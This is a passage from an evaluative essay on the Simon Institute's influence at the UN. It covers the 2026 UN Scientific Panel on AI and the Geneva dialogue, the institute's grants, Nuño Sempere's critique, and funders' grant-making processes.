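Secretary-General Guterres opened a call for candidates in October 2025, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reports that more than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 places. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

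The American vote matters for judging the institute because its stated goal included support from both the United States and China. The institute did not get both countries' support, at least in public, so the panel is not quite the one it set out to establish. But a staff of ten could hardly have reversed Washington's position, so the vote is weak evidence about the quality of the institute's work.

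The institute's part in the panel's work since then is hard to trace. Digital Watch's 2025 profile lists no formal role for it in either body, but the profile predates the experts taking office. Other organisations have left clearer records. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a meeting in New York on 5 February at which ambassadors, UN officials, companies and civil society groups discussed how to make both bodies work. A similar record of the institute's workshops, with dates and the kinds of people who came, would at least establish its access to negotiators.

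The panel held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026, and Guterres told its members that the world was looking to them for clarity (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel had four months to produce something for the dialogue in Geneva.

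The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July. The report covers AI's scientific progress and economic effects, security, human rights and several other fields. The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, and described AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as a "step change" for governance. It also identified gaps in the evidence. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

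Governments then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first AI dialogue. In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) called it a milestone and counted more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. Brookings, an American think tank, placed the meeting in a less hopeful context in its 2026 briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Bringing nearly every government together is an achievement for the UN, but attendance doesn't show what governments or companies did afterwards.

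Critics of the preliminary report have focused on independence and ambition. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence, and that without independence it would be hard to tell apart from the many interest groups in the field. They have a stake in the argument because they work at the Umeå lab, which had asked for an ethics committee to oversee the choice of members. But their concern is reasonable, since Oweke counted four of the 40 experts who work mainly for large American technology companies, and the resolution left the panel to write its own rules on conflicts of interest.

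*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, credited the panel with confronting the concentration of computing power, data and talent in a few hands more directly than earlier UN documents had, but faulted it for recommending no reforms to redistribute control over them. That criticism is really about the panel's mandate, because states had asked for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports.

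It is too early to know whether the panel or the dialogue will change how governments regulate AI. The second dialogue is planned for New York in May 2027, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Even if the panel matters a great deal, the institute could claim credit only for any difference its 2025 advice made to the panel's design, because states had already committed to creating a panel in 2024.

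## What funders and outside reviewers concluded

In its first year, the institute submitted six proposals requesting about $600,000 in total to EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism and distributes them through small committees. The institute received $46,000. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, considered the institute promising but its track record too limited for a recommendation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps the technology investor Jaan Tallinn choose grants, rejected an application without comment. This information comes from the Simon Institute's first-year report, not from the funders, but an organisation trying to raise money has little reason to invent rejections.

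EA Funds gave the $46,000 as a trial grant. It paid for a minimal version of the institute so that there would be more to evaluate after March 2022, and the institute agreed not to seek other grants above CHF 100,000 before then. Meanwhile, the institute raised smaller sums, including CHF 50,000 from the Swiss government's international law division for a project on governing existential risk. That grant is a modest endorsement from a state, but it funded a project led by one of the institute's board members, not advice on a negotiation.

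### The worry about harm

As the institute understood it, funders worried mainly that it had ambitious, public plans and little record of avoiding harm. Even a well-meaning think tank can do damage at the UN. A diplomat who first hears about existential risk from someone who explains it badly may dismiss the subject and refuse to meet the next group that raises it. Funders also thought an organisation would be harder to assess than two individuals, and harder to shut down if it failed.

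The institute replied that it was unlikely to be causing harm. It said that people with experience in international policy had told it the work was not particularly risky, and that the people most worried about the work were those who knew the least about the UN. This may be right, but people with careers in international policy are also likely to think such work is worthwhile, and the institute chose whom to cite.

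The institute's more concrete safeguard, leaving policy recommendations to subject experts, ended when it began making its own. The institute also accepted that it might still confuse important concepts, put off allies, or take up so much space that other groups stayed away. It said a lack of money made these risks worse because it had no spare staff to handle a crisis.

### The institute's estimates of its own effect

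In the same report, the institute cited three pieces of work as evidence of its value and tried to estimate what would have happened without them.

Clarissa Rios Rojas of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge asked the Simon Institute to help develop a workshop series for more than 30 researchers and policy specialists. She later reported that the institute's framing and facilitation had been "instrumental". Since the Cambridge centre started the project, it would probably have held some kind of workshop anyway, so the institute can take credit only for improving it. As a result of the workshops, the UN's disaster risk office expressed an interest in understanding catastrophic risks better. This did not commit the office to anything, but it later wrote a report with the institute, which makes the workshops a plausible first step towards real work with a UN body.

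The dinner for Oxford researchers and senior diplomats is the only example given a dollar value. A grantmaker valued this access at about $50,000 but never had to pay for it. That is more than the $46,000 EA Funds gave the entire institute, which suggests that funders name higher sums when they don't have to pay them.

To estimate influence from that price, an evaluator would need to know how likely the researchers were to meet those diplomats anyway, what they learned, whom they then advised, and whether any delegation acted differently at the Biological Weapons Convention. The institute reported only that the Oxford team would otherwise have been unlikely to meet key people in such a candid setting, and that the contacts had already been useful to other projects.

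The remaining example was the institute's research. The journal *Complexity* had accepted a paper that modelled how policies change, and the institute and the Swiss government were discussing another paper, on how well institutions fit long-term problems. Peer review is evidence about the quality of the modelling. The institute wrote that the *Complexity* paper was not meant to be directly useful to policymakers.

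Most of the people who clearly benefited in that first year were researchers and young professionals, including those who took part in about 33 career advice calls. This is a reasonable result for a new matchmaker during a pandemic that had moved most UN events online, but it is not yet influence on the UN.

The institute had promised a systematic assessment for the third quarter of 2022, but it is unclear whether it ever appeared. When the institute answered a critic after raising more money, it did not mention an assessment and referred him to its blog, which it described as incomplete and written for a UN audience.

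### Sempere's critique

The critic was Nuño Sempere, a forecaster then at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small non-profit that develops estimation methods. He asked the Simon Institute, under its first-year report, whether it wanted an "overly negative and perhaps inaccurate comment", and it answered "Yes, happily!"

Sempere doubted that the UN matters much. He pointed out that the United States and Russia negotiated New START, their treaty limiting nuclear weapons, outside the UN, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has a tiny budget. He also questioned the institute's premise that no single country can secure humanity's future, writing that the world might be in a decent position if the United States, China and perhaps Britain avoided an AI arms race. This objection has gained some force since the United States voted against the AI panel's members in 2026, because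 a UN body can do little about advanced AI if a government with leading AI companies ignores it.

Sempere's other main doubt was how much credit the institute deserved. It had done most of its work with others, so he was "really unsure" of both its Shapley value and its counterfactual effect. He asked whether the Cambridge workshops would have taken place without it, and what share of their value it had added. The institute had not provided the information needed to answer either question.

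Sempere also sketched a numerical model with a single route to impact, in which the institute improves *Our Common Agenda*, the agenda shapes the UN's development goals, and the goals change how governments spend foreign aid. A model of this kind multiplies the amount of aid by the share that the goals can influence, the agenda's effect on the goals, and the institute's effect on the agenda, so the result is zero if any of these is zero.

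A rough calculation might still tempt a donor. Rich countries gave about $200 billion in aid in 2022, and the institute was looking for about $4 million. It would have paid for itself by moving 0.002% of one year's aid from something useless to something worth its cost. But nobody could detect so small a change, let alone trace it to the institute. Sempere had already tried and failed to find out how much the existing development goals had affected American aid. The calculation also leaves out the institute's main purpose, making catastrophes less likely. Sempere guessed that the calculation was wrong and asked the institute to publish a better one.

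Even so, Sempere thought a grant made "a lot of sense from a hits-based perspective". Hits-based donors expect most of their grants to fail and hope a few large successes will make up for the failures. He was most excited about the work on *Our Common Agenda* and with the Swiss government, and wanted more detail on both.

He had little evidence to go on beyond the institute's report and his own general knowledge, and he labelled his comment "not too sure". His employer and the institute both received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the first half of 2022, but this gave him no obvious reason to be harsh or kind.

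The institute thanked Sempere for "very reasonable critiques" but left them mostly unanswered, explaining that a full response was never the best use of its time. By then it had secured about two years of funding, and it accepted that he might "understandably remain on the fence". Sempere later expressed some regret, more about his tone and the standard he had set than about the doubts themselves. He still didn't think he had been "exactly wrong", but he called the standard "in some sense inhuman" and said he would now give such feedback in private.

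### Grants since 2022

Much larger grants followed soon after the first-year report. By July 2022 the institute had received $820,000 from the FTX Future Fund, a cryptocurrency exchange's charitable fund, according to an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which had turned the institute down a year earlier, recommended $381,000. In 2024 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended almost $1.5 million. Two further grants appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

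| Year | Funder | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $820,000 | The fund closed later that year |
| 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $381,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1,461,194 | General support over two years |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $364,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $400,000 | General support |

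These grants total about $3.4 million, not far below the $4 million the institute said in 2022 it could use by 2025.

The sudden change in 2022 is weak evidence that funders had discovered new influence at the UN. The institute had little more to show than the record it had described in April, but more money was available. The FTX Future Fund had opened in February and gave quickly until the FTX exchange collapsed in November.

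Open Philanthropy's public explanation of its grant is two sentences long. It describes the institute as a think tank that works to reduce global catastrophic risks through multilateral governance, and places the grant under Open Philanthropy's work on advanced AI. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists the same grant but describes the institute as working on international cooperation over "frontier AI", probably because of the institute's newer focus. Neither description mentions a UN text, a negotiation or a result.

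The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains its method in detail but gives no reasons for individual grants. Each member of a panel of "recommenders" estimates how much good every additional dollar to an applicant would do, and the recommenders then discuss and revise their estimates. Tallinn similarly specifies how far to defer to each recommender. Software uses these judgements to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the outcome. The fund designed the system to favour applications that excite at least one recommender, and warns that the grants do not represent the panel's average opinion.

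The institute seems to have benefited from this design. In 2024 and 2025 the panel had twelve members, with six on a Main Track and three each on tracks for fairness and freedom. The Main Track recommended $344,000 of the institute's $364,000 in 2024 and the full $400,000 in 2025. The other two tracks recommended nothing in either year. A simulated recommender, which averaged everyone's judgements, accounted for the remaining $20,000 in 2024 and nothing in 2025. One or two enthusiasts could be responsible for support of this kind. However, the fund marks any grant that a recommender wants to disown publicly, and none of the institute's three grants is marked.

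The Survival and Flourishing Fund also calculated what it would have recommended with a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) shows that the institute would have received another $190,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, and another $450,000 if it had been $10 million larger. The institute is not on the next year's list, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The recommenders may have become less keen, or may have thought that $400,000 was enough. The additional sum may also have been too small to include, since the list omits sums that are both below $100,000 and below a tenth of what the organisation had asked for.

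The grants add little to the public evidence of the institute's influence. A funder makes a grant because it believes the money will probably do more good there than elsewhere, which can be sensible even if the organisation has achieved nothing so far. It could publish the same two sentences about the grant whether it had seen a letter from an ambassador crediting the institute with a clause or merely liked the founders' plans. The private applications may contain much more evidence.

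Repeat grants are somewhat better evidence than first grants, because the funder has had a chance to see what came of the earlier money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made two repeat grants to the institute. But the five grants are not fully independent judgements, because recommenders confer with one another and donors in a small field know who else has given.

Funders may also have little reason to work out which group deserves credit. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which had helped convene the discussions behind the founders' 2024 joint paper on AI's risks. If both groups pushed for the same feature of the AI panel, a donor to both only needs to know whether they made a difference together.

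Renewals in 2026 would be informative because funders could by then have reviewed both the Summit and the negotiations over the AI panel. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant should have ended around then, and it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving renewed it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round and to announce its recommendations in the autumn. It is also unclear whether the institute is among the recipients.

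### A donor's guide and the view from Geneva

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was one of the three Freedom Track recommenders in both 2024 and 2025. His guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, includes an entry on the institute. That is mildly favourable, because he leaves out organisations that he considers a poor use of additional money. He grades his confidence in each choice as high, medium or low, and regards even a low grade as "high praise".

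As a recommender, Mowshowitz could read applications that the public cannot. But he warned that he didn't have time to seriously investigate all the promising ones and relied heavily on rules of thumb. He is also close to the fund, which recommended $33,000 for his charity, Balsa, in 2024. His track's decision to recommend nothing for the institute doesn't reveal his opinion of it, since two other people were on the track and the Main Track was already supporting the institute.

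The guide is now a year old, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (December 2026) that he had not had time to update it. It therefore predates the AI panel's first report and the first AI dialogue, which would have given him more evidence to judge.

Mowshowitz advises donors to give where they have local knowledge, because they can recognise good work that outsiders miss. For the institute, the people with local knowledge are diplomats and UN staff, some of whom appear in its first-year report. The UN office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention welcomed a talk on catastrophic biological risks that the institute arranged in 2021, as a way to make the issue more visible. The UN Library and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which trains officials, invited the institute to run its pandemic exercise.

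Being invited is better evidence than being praised, because the host gives up time and lends its name. The invitations show that these bodies found the institute useful as a trainer and organiser, which is what it set out to be in 2021. The event page *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute* praises the institute's reputation, but that praise is harder to use because the page names none of the diplomats or organisations involved, so a donor would not know whom to ask to confirm it.
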